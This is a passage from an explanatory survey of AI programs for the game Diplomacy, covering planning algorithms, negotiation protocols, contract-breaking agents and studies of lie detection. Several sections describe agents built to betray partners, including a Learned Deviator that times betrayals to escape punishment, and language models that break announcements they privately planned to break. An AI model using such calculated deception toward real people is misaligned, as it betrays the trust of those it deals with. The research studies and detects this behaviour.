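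The value of Italy's options depends on what Austria and the others do, and their choices depend on Italy's. piKL therefore applies the rule to all seven players over many rounds. In each round, it averages the value of each action over the choices the others have made so far, updates every player's policy and draws new choices. (The early rounds include an extra smoothing term, which shrinks towards zero and leaves the rule above.)

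Bakhtin and colleagues report that piKL predicts human moves at least as accurately as imitation does and plays much better. Cicero later used a version of piKL whose predictions also depended on the conversation.

### Diplodocus

With a single λ, every player has the same balance between habit and calculation. Diplodocus, a program by Bakhtin and colleagues, instead draws a separate λ for each player in each round of planning. This can be interpreted as uncertainty about which type of player the program faces.

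The difference matters most when following a habit means giving up a large gain. If Italy is equally likely to have λ = 1 or λ = 0.02, the chance of betrayal in the example above is about 60 per cent, the average of 22 and 97. A single λ of about 0.056 gives the same prediction. If the gain from betrayal then rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the chance that Italy honours the deal falls to 2 per cent with the single λ but only to 37 per cent with the mixture, because a player with λ = 1 still usually keeps the deal.

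After the first turn, Diplodocus predicted that people would follow human habits but gave those habits little weight in its own decisions. It modeled the players' actions with values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 but chose its own with λ = 0.0001. At that value, a gain of 0.001 multiplies the odds of an action by about 22,000. On the first turn, it used higher values to make its openings more varied and more like people's.

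Its training followed DORA's, except that it used this form of planning and kept the anchor fixed throughout. The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. Diplodocus-Low was trained with a lower λ, which let its play move further from the anchor. Both versions played in the same 200-game tournament as DORA and BRBot, a program that had learned a best response to the imitation of human play. The ± figures are standard errors, and the ranks include only participants who played at least five games.

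| Program | Basis of its training | Average score over 50 games | Rank of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a human anchor | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to imitated people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

In each game, one program played against six people from a pool of 62, and all the players were anonymous. The people knew that one opponent was a program but not which. The organizers paid them by the hour so that nobody would profit from collusion. Games ended at random from the game year 1909 onwards. Players knew the odds but not the date, so they could not plan a betrayal for the last turn. A contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

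The person ranked second averaged 25 per cent, with a standard error of 6 points, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. It also leaves the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot uncertain. The gap was clear against a mixed group of programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent and BRBot scored 18 per cent, each with a standard error of 1 point. BRBot probably did worse because it had learned to exploit blunders that the imitation model makes and people mostly avoid.

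### A language model that writes only orders

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used piKL to train a language model, Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 8B, which was given a description of the board in words. DipNet supplied the games, and piKL calculated the value of each action. The researchers then trained the model to choose orders one unit at a time, giving more weight to higher-value orders.

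Dividing the task by unit was essential. Against six copies of DipNet, the unit-by-unit model scored 9.9 per cent without training and 29.4 per cent with it. A version that had to write all its orders at once scored 0.8 per cent even after training.

In games among a group of programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0 per cent and Cicero, playing without messages, averaged 20.8 per cent. Neither planned ahead during these games. Against six copies of Cicero that did plan ahead, one copy of DipLLM scored 16.7 per cent. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5 per cent as much training data as Cicero, though they inferred Cicero's figure from the number of processors it used. They did not test DipLLM against people or Diplodocus, so their results do not show whether it could work with human partners.

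### Signals in the orders

No-press players have signals besides unrequested support. They can propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter. The type of unit a player builds can also be a signal, since armies and fleets threaten different neighbours. Goff thought SearchBot, playing Russia, had successfully signalled an alliance to Turkey in 1903. He then criticized it for building a fleet in Sevastopol, which warned Turkey of an attack.

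Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who later helped develop Cicero, describes similar signals from Diplodocus in *AI Finds A Way*. In one game, he played Austria and the program played Italy. It moved into one of his home centres early, which often means war, but then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units where they needed no help. He took this as an offer to work together and left himself "a little open to it", and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

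The program may not have prepared this stab in advance, though it looks carefully prepared from Zijlstra's side. Diplodocus planned afresh each turn and searched only one turn ahead. Its friendly orders may have been the best choice until Austria was no longer well defended, when attacking became better. One of the experts who reviewed the tournament complained that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes undid its good signalling.

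Zijlstra was also struck by how Diplodocus played Germany, which people usually treat as an army power. It built fleets and went for Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Most French players could have attacked but did not, because they did not see a German navy as a threat. In another game, the program gave up all of England, so it could not build units, but it later recaptured its homeland and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra says he now fights harder for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia, but he still finds the full German opening too risky. These are one player's memories of striking games, so they do not show how often such play succeeded.

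Signals only work if they distinguish one player from another. One expert found that BRBot made friendly gestures to every power at once, which he considered the same as making none, especially since it still attacked when it could. The experts also disagreed about what counted as a useful signal. One called Diplodocus-Low's support orders accurate and very human, while another found many of them meaningless.

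### What silence cannot convey

Orders are a poor substitute for messages. Players see each other's orders only after everyone has moved, so two allies cannot use them to coordinate their moves for the same turn. All seven players also see the orders, so allies cannot share a secret this way, such as the coin toss in the attack on Denmark or Holland.

Orders are also a poor way to express conditions and reasons. Italy can support an Austrian army, but it cannot offer that support in exchange for help in Bulgaria. If Italy enters an Austrian province by agreement, other players cannot tell the move from an invasion. Italy also cannot ask Austria about its plans or report a promise Germany made.

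Human games show how much coordination may depend on talk. Paquette and colleagues measured support between powers in games with different rules on messages.

| Messages allowed | Share of supports given to another power | Share of those that were decisive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Public only | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| Private | 14.4% | 23.6% |

People supported one another about as often with private messages as without any, but their support was decisive three times as often. It was also decisive about twice as often as in games with only public messages, which fits the advantage of private plans over public ones.

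The comparison probably overstates how much talk improved coordination. Players who can't send messages often give support as a signal, knowing it won't affect the fighting, and players who can write have less need to do this. The games also had different players, and relatively few used public messages.

Talk may matter most at the start. Goff reviewed a game in which SearchBot's Austria came under attack almost immediately. He said that luck largely determines who is attacked early in no-press play, while players have a great deal of control over this in games with talk. He thought SearchBot's tactics were good enough once it had a start, but wondered whether it would get one. An expert had a similar concern about Diplodocus-High, the tournament winner. He saw it make little effort to cooperate and thought that this style, which works for many strong no-press players, would fail in games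 with messages.

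## What do formal proposals and promises add?

Programs could exchange proposals in Diplomacy long before they could hold a conversation in English. Their programmers gave them formal languages with small vocabularies, so reading a proposal was easy and the hard part was deciding whether to accept it. These games help show what an agreement is worth apart from the language used to make it.

### Diplomat

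Kraus and Lehmann pointed out in *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* that a Diplomacy program, unlike a chess program, has to choose goals and then explain them to potential allies or hide them. Their program, Diplomat, had five modules modelled on a wartime government. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) lists the modules as the Prime Minister, the Ministry of Defense, the Foreign Office, Headquarters and Intelligence. Tan (2019) explains in *Agent Madoff* that other players dealt only with the Prime Minister, which could consult another module before replying.

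Diplomat's language had declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann (1989), in *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations*, give an example of a suggestion from Turkey to Russia in the spring of 1902, that Turkey attack Serbia with Russia's help and that a Russian army move from Warsaw to Galicia. When Diplomat received such a suggestion, it filled in the missing details, searched for a complete plan that fitted the suggestion, and compared the plan's expected profit with that of other plans. It gave a vaguer suggestion, such as cooperation between England and France against Germany, only a quick check, and kept negotiating if there was any hope of profit.

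Diplomat could evaluate more than 70 per cent of the suggestions it received, and it asked for more details about the rest. It also estimated how willing each player was to take risks, which helped it judge whether that player would keep a promise. Kraus and colleagues examined 63 of its agreements and found that it had correctly predicted the ally's intentions in 92 per cent of them. They do not report how many of these agreements the allies kept. If the allies kept 58 of the 63, a program that always predicted they would keep their agreements would also have been right 92 per cent of the time.

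Diplomat broke some of its agreements at random. The probability depended on personality settings, such as loyalty, which could change between games. Most of its human opponents could not tell which player was the program.

The 1995 paper reports that Diplomat consistently played better than people. However, *Automated Negotiations*, a later review by Lin and Kraus, acknowledges that Diplomat played too few games for statistical significance. Its results also depend on both its negotiation and its skill at moving units, so they do not show how much its agreements helped.

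### What does "peace" mean?

*Coding Press*, a set of notes on how the program Albert negotiates in DAIDE's language, includes this message:

`PRP (ALY (ENG FRA) VSS (GER))`

In the formal language, a player can propose that England and France form an alliance against Germany. The agent Albert treats an alliance as a peace agreement with a common enemy. At higher levels of the language, players can also divide the supply centres among themselves (level 40) or put one multipart deal inside another (level 50).

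Players can still disagree about what a formal term means. Albert treats a peace as broken if the other power moves into a province that contains one of Albert's units or supply centres, or supports someone else's move there. When Albert plays England, it also counts a move into Wales, which has no supply centre but borders only English ones. Any breach is an act of war and cancels all other agreements with that power. A program with a narrower definition of peace could enter Wales without breaking its promise as it defines it, and Albert would still treat the move as an act of war. Proposals for particular orders avoid this problem because players can compare them directly with the orders that are revealed.

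### A league for negotiating programs

From 2017 to 2019, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition included a Diplomacy league. Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of a program. An existing program, D-Brane, chose the orders and always carried out the negotiator's promises, so no entrant could gain from better tactics or from lying.

A deal could contain two kinds of promise. One committed a unit to a particular order in a particular season. The other created a demilitarized zone, a set of provinces that the powers named in the deal agreed not to enter that season.

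Tan's program, Agent Madoff, which he wrote for the 2017 league, decided which deals to accept with hand-written formulas. If another power asked for support to hold a province, the probability that Madoff would agree was

0.3 × *F* + 0.2 × (1 − *S*) + 0.5 × (1 − *N*),

where *F* is how friendly the other power has been, *S* is its strength and *N* is Madoff's own need for the unit, all on a scale from 0 to 1. For the friendliest possible power with three supply centres (*S* = 0.07) and a unit with nothing better to do than hold (*N* = 0.5), the probability is 74 per cent. The formula does not consider what position the deal would produce.

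In the first round of the 2019 league, four copies of an entrant played against three silent copies of D-Brane. The organizers made the task easier by giving the negotiators powers known to work well together, but D-Brane still scored 15.15, compared with 14.75 for the best entrant, Saitama (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020, *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*). No entrant had beaten the silent program in the two previous years either.

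In the second round, the entrants played against one another.

| Program | Score in the second round | Its proposals that others accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo A | 6.68 | 4,393 |
| D-Brane (silent) | 5.56 | None |
| DipBrain | 5.06 | 4,373 |
| Saitama | 4.88 | 9,091 |
| BackstabAgent | 4.20 | 6,585 |

Saitama made the most successful proposals but scored less than D-Brane, which made none. Oslo A did best with a very simple method. It used D-Brane to find the moves it would make without any agreement, then asked other players to support those moves. Its programmers had also meant it to accept proposals and make counter-offers, but bugs prevented this. It therefore received help without giving any, and its deals could not hurt it.

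Because of the same bugs, copies of Oslo A never made a deal with one another, so they were also effectively silent in the first round. They scored only 14.62, compared with D-Brane's 15.15. Bad deals cannot explain that gap, which may reflect chance or the choice of powers. The second round is better evidence that deals did harm.

Aydoğan and colleagues blame bugs, the short time entrants had to write their programs, and a lack of planning. Most programs proposed deals only for the current turn, but two players can seldom both benefit in the same turn. The programs needed to give help in one turn and receive it in a later one. The organizers ended the Diplomacy league after 2019.

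### Contracts between learned players

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had much more success with a similar design. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, they added negotiation to the no-press programs that Anthony and colleagues had trained. The negotiators used the same networks to choose orders as the opponents that didn't negotiate, so only the agreements could give the negotiators an advantage.

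A contract limits what two players may order on the coming turn. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which one player must move from Piedmont to Marseilles and must not move from Ruhr to Burgundy, while the other must move from Brest to Gascony. In the first experiments, the players could not break their contracts.

The researchers tested two protocols, or sets of rules for reaching a contract. The Mutual Proposal protocol allows only one kind of contract, a promise of peace for the coming turn:

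1. Each player decides, for each of the other six, whether to propose peace.
2. If two players propose it to each other, the contract binds them both.

Peace means not moving into a province the other player occupies, not entering or holding a supply centre the other player owns, and not helping anyone else do so. A player can be at peace with several others at once.

The Propose-Choose protocol allows more detailed contracts, which specify an order for every unit of both players:

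1. Each player may propose one contract to each of the others.
2. Each player chooses one contract from all those it has sent or received. It may also accept either of the two contracts that it and the same partner have proposed to each other.
3. If two players choose the same contract, it binds them. If both would accept either contract but prefer different ones, the program picks one at random.

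A player can have only one partner per turn. A player that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to a better offer.

### How much is a contract worth?

To value a peace contract, an agent first simulates the coming turn several times without the contract. Each time, it draws orders for all seven players from the policy network and uses the value network to estimate its own chance of winning from the resulting position. It then repeats the same simulations, replacing only the two partners' orders that would break the peace. Keeping everything else the same makes the contract's effect easier to detect.

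Suppose Austria is considering peace with Italy and runs four simulations, with these invented results.

| What happens without peace | Austria's chance of winning without peace | With peace |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks the other | 12% | 12% |
| Austria takes Venice | 20% | 16% |
| Italy takes Trieste | 8% | 18% |
| Neither attacks the other | 16% | 16% |
| Average | 14% | 15.5% |

Austria proposes peace because its average chance of winning is higher with the contract. Italy agrees only if it also expects to gain.

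The Propose-Choose protocol allows too many contracts for an agent to check them all. The agent samples orders for itself and a possible partner, keeps the most promising for each, and considers every combination of those. It scores each contract by the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that multiplies the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal, so a contract that gives one player all the gains scores zero.

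The agent also has to consider that the partner could make a deal with someone else. Suppose that without a contract, Austria has a 14 per cent chance of winning and Italy has 12 per cent. Austria compares three possible contracts.

| Contract | Austria's chance | Italy's chance | Score if Italy has no other offer | Score if a deal with France would give Italy 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 13% | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0, since Italy would refuse |
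| B | 17% | 15% | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| C | 16% | 16% | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Austria should propose B if Italy has no alternative and C if Italy can turn to France. But France's offer depends on what France could get from other players, whose offers depend on their own alternatives. The agent therefore repeatedly simulates the bargaining among all seven players and adjusts its estimate of each player's alternatives before it makes an offer.

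### The gain from binding contracts

Kramár and colleagues tested every mix of negotiators and silent players, from one negotiator to six, and measured win rates over 10,000 games. Negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent players with the Mutual Proposal protocol and up to 2.49 times as often with Propose-Choose. The advantage increased with the number of negotiators because each had more possible partners.

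These ratios can make the benefit to each negotiator look larger than it is. If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as one silent player, and every game has a winner, each negotiator wins 15.6 per cent of games, slightly more than an equal share of 14.3 per cent. The silent player wins 6.3 per cent, less than half an equal share. When almost everyone negotiates, the ratio mainly reflects how much a player loses by being left out.

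Like most deals in the league, the contracts covered only the coming turn, so the short duration of the league's deals cannot fully explain why its programs gained so little. DeepMind's agents had a value network that could estimate how a deal would affect the rest of the game. They also checked whether each contract would benefit both sides.

### What happens when players can break contracts?

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that negotiated in the same way but could break their contracts. They called these agents deviators.

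A Simple Deviator chooses orders as if it had no contracts, ignoring even its partner's promise to cooperate. It still won significantly more often than honest agents, probably because the contract restricted its partner's orders but not its own.

A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep their contract and finds its own best orders on that basis. It compares these with the best orders the contract allows, and breaks the contract if doing so has even a slightly higher expected value. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as honest agents, which continued to trust them however often they broke their word.

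### Punishing broken promises

The researchers then tested two kinds of agent that keep their own contracts but respond when a partner breaks one. One, the Binary Negotiator, refuses to make further contracts with that partner for the rest of the game. This refusal greatly reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators and, in some mixes of players, eliminated it.

A Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the deviator lose. Before a betrayal, it chooses the orders that give it the highest chance of winning, *V*ᵢ. After player *j* betrays it, it maximizes

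*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ

for the rest of the game. The number α sets how much it cares about hurting the deviator, and the researchers used α = 1.

Suppose Italy has betrayed Austria, and Austria must choose between two sets of orders. The first would give Austria an 18 per cent chance of winning and Italy 16 per cent. The second would give Austria 16 per cent and Italy 8 per cent. Before the betrayal, Austria would have chosen the first. Now it subtracts Italy's chance, multiplied by α, from its own. With α at 1, it chooses the second, because 16 − 8 is greater than 18 − 16, and so gives up 2 percentage points to take 8 from Italy. With α below 0.25, it would still choose the first.

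Sanctioning deviators was more effective than refusing to negotiate with them. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the agents they betrayed. Only a deviator's victims punished it, so this result did not depend on the deviator's reputation among the other players.

Conditional Deviators are easy to punish because they break contracts early and for small gains. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which stays honest until the immediate gain from breaking a contract is above one threshold and a measure of how much the other players could hurt it in return is below another.

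That measure is the smaller of two numbers: the strongest contract partner's chance of winning, and the combined chance of everyone except the deviator and that partner. A weak partner cannot retaliate effectively, and a strong partner is already the deviator's main rival when everyone else is weak, so it would probably attack anyway. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents. The best pairs gave these results.

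| Result for the Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in win rate over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a betrayal that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The advantage is relative, so a player that would otherwise win 14.3 per cent of games gains only about a quarter of a percentage point. Punishment removed most of the incentive to break promises, but a well-timed betrayal could still improve a player's chances. The high win rate in games with a betrayal does not measure the benefit of betraying, because the agent waited for positions where betrayal offered a large gain at little risk.

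The same threat would probably be less effective in games that stop as early as Cicero's did, because they leave less time for punishment.

Punishing others also puts an agent at a disadvantage, as the example with Austria shows, so an agent that cares only about winning would do better to leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not quite stable. If the agents kept learning, they might stop punishing or begin to break contracts themselves. The researchers suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, could help.

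### From contracts to English

A Sanctioning Agent can always tell whether its partner has kept a contract, because the contract lists the permitted orders and everyone sees the actual orders after the turn. Promises written in ordinary English are often harder to check.

| What Italy writes to Austria | Which orders would break the promise? |
|---|---|
| "Tyrolia will support Vienna to Bohemia this spring." | Any other order to the army in Tyrolia |
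| "I won't attack you this year." | A move to Vienna would, but a move to Bohemia might not |
| "I'll support you into Bohemia if Germany leaves me alone." | It depends on what Germany does and what counts as being left alone |
| "You should be fine in Bohemia." | None, although Austria may rely on it |

Wongkamjan and colleagues translated human messages into abstract meaning representation, a formal notation for sentence meaning, to separate tactical content from general conversation. Few of the messages fully specified an action, so a program that could respond only to complete proposals would miss most of what people discuss.

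Misunderstandings are especially harmful to a program that never forgives a broken promise. Suppose it wrongly judges 1 per cent of a partner's kept promises to be broken. After 50 kept promises, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. After a false accusation, the program would attack an honest ally for the rest of the game. If it required clearer evidence before punishing anyone, opponents could exploit vague wording.

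People are also harder to persuade than DeepMind's agents. All seven players in those games used the same networks, so an agent could use its partner's own function to estimate what the partner would gain. A human partner may value the position differently, distrust a fair offer or want to know the reason for it. Kramár and colleagues did not train their agents to stay close to human play after the initial imitation, and tested them only against other programs.

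In other ways, their contracts leave out much of what makes talk useful. England and France could use one to agree to attack Denmark, but not to bring in Russia as a third partner or to promise help next year in return for help now. England also could not use one to warn France that Germany had proposed attacking it.

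## Can a message reveal what its sender will do?

A player who receives a message in English has to work out what the sender is promising and whether the sender will do it.

*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the messages between Italy and Germany in one online game. Germany was a beginner, and Italy won a prize for telling the most successful lies. Senders privately marked each message as true or a lie before sending it, and recipients marked whether they believed it. The correspondence illustrates five difficulties.

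A message may be a lie. As its relationship with Germany broke down, Italy wrote, "If I were lying to you, I'd smile and say 'that sounds great.'" Italy marked this message as a lie. Germany marked it as true but then attacked Italy.

The sender may change plans after sending a message. For example, Germany tells Italy that it has offered to help England in Sweden in return for help in Belgium. Before England replies, Germany writes that it has been thinking about the game all day and now prefers another plan. Germany may have meant the offer when it made it, but the offer is now a poor guide to its orders.

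A message may be too vague to show what its sender will do. For example, Germany asks Italy for help in taking Marseilles, and Italy says it will "certainly consider that", which is consistent with any orders Italy then gives. Readers may also disagree about what a message is for. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, three experts labelled 128 messages with tactics such as reasoning, reassurance and building rapport. Their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and paid crowd workers agreed with them much less.

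Most conversations are hidden from any one player. Italy warns Germany that England and France have each suggested an Italian attack on Munich with French support. Germany cannot see either conversation, so it cannot check the warning or find out how Italy replied. Italy likewise cannot see what Germany tells England, and Germany later admits to having let the warning slip to England.

Finally, a message can influence the moves it appears to predict. Italy promises to support Germany's army in Munich and asks Germany not to move it. Germany answers, "Okay, can do." Germany's reply predicts its orders well, but only because Italy's message helped determine them. If Germany had distrusted Italy and moved the army, Italy's support would have failed even if Italy's promise was sincere.

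### The language before a betrayal

Niculae and colleagues looked for signs of betrayal in about 145,000 messages from their 249 online games. They could not ask the players about their intentions, so they defined friendship and betrayal by the players' orders. Two players were friends if they had helped each other repeatedly over at least three seasons. A friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, such as an invasion or support for the other's enemy.

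Older friendships were less likely to end, with the chance falling from 35 per cent at two seasons to 23 per cent once the players had helped each other for ten seasons or more. To separate the effect of language from that of age, Niculae and colleagues matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar point in the game. They used only messages sent before the last friendly act, while the victim was still cooperating.

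Three differences stood out:

- Sentiment: the eventual betrayer wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships did.
- Talk of the future: the victim used more planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than the betrayer did.
- Politeness: over the whole friendship the victim was slightly less polite, though the evidence for this was weak. As the betrayal approached, the victim became more polite and the betrayer less so.

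These cues had little predictive power. A simple statistical model used them to judge whether a season came from a friendship that would end in betrayal. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing that the friendship would last.

A second model looked only at friendships that ended in betrayal, and tried to pick out the season just before the last friendly act. Only 14 per cent of the seasons were of this kind, so accuracy would be misleading: a model that never gave a warning would be right 86 per cent of the time. Researchers instead use *precision*, the share of warnings that are correct, and *recall*, the share of real cases that receive a warning. The F1 score combines them:

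F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The model's F1 was 0.31. Giving a warning every season would have scored 0.25.

Niculae and colleagues point out that the victims saw none of these betrayals coming. This is partly a result of how the researchers chose the cases, since a player who suspected a betrayal and attacked first would not appear in the data as a victim.

The cues also have more than one explanation. Victims made more plans and requests as the betrayal approached. Perhaps the betrayer had already decided and was letting the victim do the planning, or perhaps the requests strained the alliance and helped end it. The orders cannot show when the betrayer decided.

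### Asking players when they lied

Peskov and colleagues could separate lies from changes of plan because they asked senders whether each message was a lie. They recruited players, from beginners to top-ranked experts, for twelve games. The players wrote to each other through a chat program that sent each message only after the sender had marked it. The researchers defined a lie as saying what one knows to be false in order to deceive, and told players to count a message that mixed truth and lies as a lie. Players earned at least $40 for finishing a game, and the most successful liar in each game received another $10.

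Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9 per cent. Recipients suspected about as many messages, but only a quarter of those were lies, and they caught only about one lie in five. This was still better than random guessing. In one of the games, according to *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), recipients had an F1 score of 0.25 for detecting lies, against 0.09 for random guesses.

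Peskov and colleagues then trained classifiers to sort messages into lies and truths. The best was a neural network that used each message, the earlier conversation, and which of the two players had more supply centres. It detected lies about as well as the recipients did.

People and the program missed different lies. People could check some claims with other players, so they were better at catching a false denial such as "Don't believe Turkey, I said nothing of the sort". The program was fooled less easily than people by long apologies and promises of lasting alliance. Both did best with specific claims, and half of the lies that both caught contained the word "support". Words such as "sincerely" and "frankly" were more common in lies, while "dude" and "man" suggested honesty. Most lies fooled both because they looked like ordinary messages.

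In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) later trained a much smaller classifier on the same games, treating messages not marked as lies as unlabelled rather than honest. They report that its F1 scores on lies and truths averaged 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the human recipients. A program that labelled every message honest would average about 0.49, because its F1 would be nearly perfect on truths and zero on lies. If the classifier's F1 on truths was about 0.95, its F1 on lies was only about 0.25.

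### Is the offer too good to be true?

The classifiers described so far knew little or nothing about the position on the board. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's value function to work out who would gain and lose if a proposal were a trick. They call their method CTRL-D. It has four steps:

1. A program translates the message into a formal proposal, which contains the orders the sender wants from the recipient (*r*′) and the orders the sender promises to give (*s*′).
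2. Cicero's policy supplies the orders the recipient might have given without the proposal (*r*). The method also considers orders the sender might give instead of the promised ones (*s*).
3. The value function estimates how well the recipient (*u*ᴿ) and the sender (*u*ˢ) would do under different combinations of these orders. Three differences between the estimates measure how suspicious the proposal is.
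4. A neural network receives the three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording, and estimates the probability that the message is a lie.

The three differences are

bait = *u*ᴿ(*r*′, *s*′) − *u*ᴿ(*r*, *s*′)

switch = *u*ᴿ(*r*′, *s*′) − *u*ᴿ(*r*′, *s*)

edge = *u*ˢ(*r*′, *s*) − *u*ˢ(*r*, *s*).

In an example from the paper, Austria says that Turkey is about to attack Serbia and asks Italy to support the Austrian unit there. Italy would otherwise attack Vienna. Austria actually plans to attack the Italian unit in Trieste.

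| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's gain from supporting Serbia instead of attacking Vienna, if Austria keeps its word | 0.054 |
| Switch | Italy's loss if it supports Serbia and Austria attacks Trieste instead of holding | 0.102 |
| Edge | Austria's gain, when it attacks Trieste, from Italy supporting Serbia instead of attacking Vienna | 0.011 |

All three are positive, so the offer is attractive to Italy, dangerous if false, and useful to a dishonest Austria. But none of the three measures how much Italy loses in total by believing Austria. Measuring that loss would require assuming that Austria attacks Trieste, then comparing Italy's result when it supports Serbia with its result when it attacks Vienna.

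High values do not prove dishonesty either, because any promise worth having makes the recipient better off if the sender keeps it, and often worse off if the sender breaks it. When Wongkamjan and colleagues flagged every message for which all three values exceeded set thresholds, only 14 per cent of the flagged messages were lies, and their full method also needed the wording of the messages.

The network was trained on 1,844 messages from Peskov's games and tested on another 1,000, of which 80 were lies. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model, received each message, the board and the orders that Cicero expected from the sender. In one version, Llama judged directly whether the message was deceptive. In the other, it compared the expected orders with the promised ones, and a message counted as deceptive if at least half of the orders did not match.

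| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama, direct judgment | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparison of orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Peskov and colleagues' neural network | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Human recipients | 25.2% | 20.3% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Llama, judging messages directly, wrongly flagged 412 honest ones. In one of these, France said it was supporting a move at sea and asked for support in Spain. Cicero expected a French army to hold in Munich, but Llama misread this as an attack on Germany and therefore a contradiction. Neither asking Llama to reason step by step nor giving it the bait, switch and edge values helped. A stronger model might make fewer such mistakes, so the comparison does not show how well language models in general can detect lies.

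The last two rows also call for caution, because the human score probably comes from a different set of messages. It matches the score Peskov and colleagues reported for their own two test games.

CTRL-D's only false alarm was a message in which Germany offered Russia a deal. Germany could have gained from betraying Russia that turn, but it kept its word. The value function can detect when a player has an incentive to lie, but players with that incentive often stay honest.

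Of the 61 lies the method missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could turn into orders, and the program had translated the other 20 incorrectly. After the researchers corrected the translations by hand, recall rose to 30 per cent. It reached 41 per cent when they tested only messages that explicitly proposed moves, though precision fell to 87 per cent. In a rough sorting by keyword, only 286 of the 842 lies in Peskov's games concerned moves. Others offered false excuses, claimed not to have a plan, or professed friendship.

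### What is a warning worth?

Lies made up 8 per cent of the messages in the test, compared with 4.9 per cent in the twelve games as a whole. When lies are rarer, a larger share of a method's warnings are false, even if it still flags the same proportions of lies and honest messages.

In the test, CTRL-D caught 23.8 per cent of lies and flagged 1 of 920 honest messages. Llama's direct judgment caught 55.1 per cent of lies and flagged 412 of the 920 honest messages. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 messages were lies, CTRL-D would flag about 12 lies and 1 honest message, while Llama would flag about 28 lies and 425 honest messages.

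| Method | Lies flagged, out of 50 | Honest messages flagged, out of 950 | Chance that a flagged message is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 12 | 1 | 92% |
| Llama, direct judgment | 28 | 425 | 6% |

A warning from Llama would raise the chance that a message is a lie only from 5 to 6 per cent. A warning from CTRL-D would be much more useful, but the absence of one would lower the chance only to about 4 per cent, because 38 of the 987 messages CTRL-D left unflagged would still be lies.

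In the earlier example about Bohemia, Austria should stay at home if it puts the chance of an Italian attack on Vienna above one third. Suppose a lie from Italy always meant such an attack. Austria should then stay at home after a warning from CTRL-D but ignore one from Llama. Austria's own suspicions would not justify staying at home either if they were right only a quarter of the time, as those of Peskov's players were.

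The 92 per cent figure is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm. With five false alarms, precision in the original test would have been 79 per cent. Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried CTRL-D on the much larger webDiplomacy collection, where it flagged 1.4 per cent of messages and 73 per cent of its warnings were correct.

That second test measured something slightly different, because the players on webDiplomacy had not marked their lies. Human reviewers instead compared the sender's promises with the orders that followed. They would therefore count a player who made an honest promise and then changed plans as a liar, but would miss a player who lied about a conversation with Turkey and still gave the promised orders.

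Precision and recall also give every lie equal weight. In the game where Italy lied successfully, the other surviving players joined forces against Italy once it had become too strong. Italy convinced each of them that it would accept a draw, then attacked and eliminated Austria. The players told more lies that year than in any other. A detector that caught one lie in five over the whole game could easily have missed the ones that mattered most. Wongkamjan and colleagues have not yet tested whether CTRL-D's warnings help people during a game.

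### Predicting actions instead of lies

Even a perfect lie detector could reveal to Austria only what Italy intended when it wrote, and Italy could still change its mind before acting. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference between intention and action with language models in six simpler games. In each of ten rounds, the models stated a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. When a model broke its announcement, it had usually planned to. In the games with the most deception, this was true of over 90 per cent of the broken announcements.

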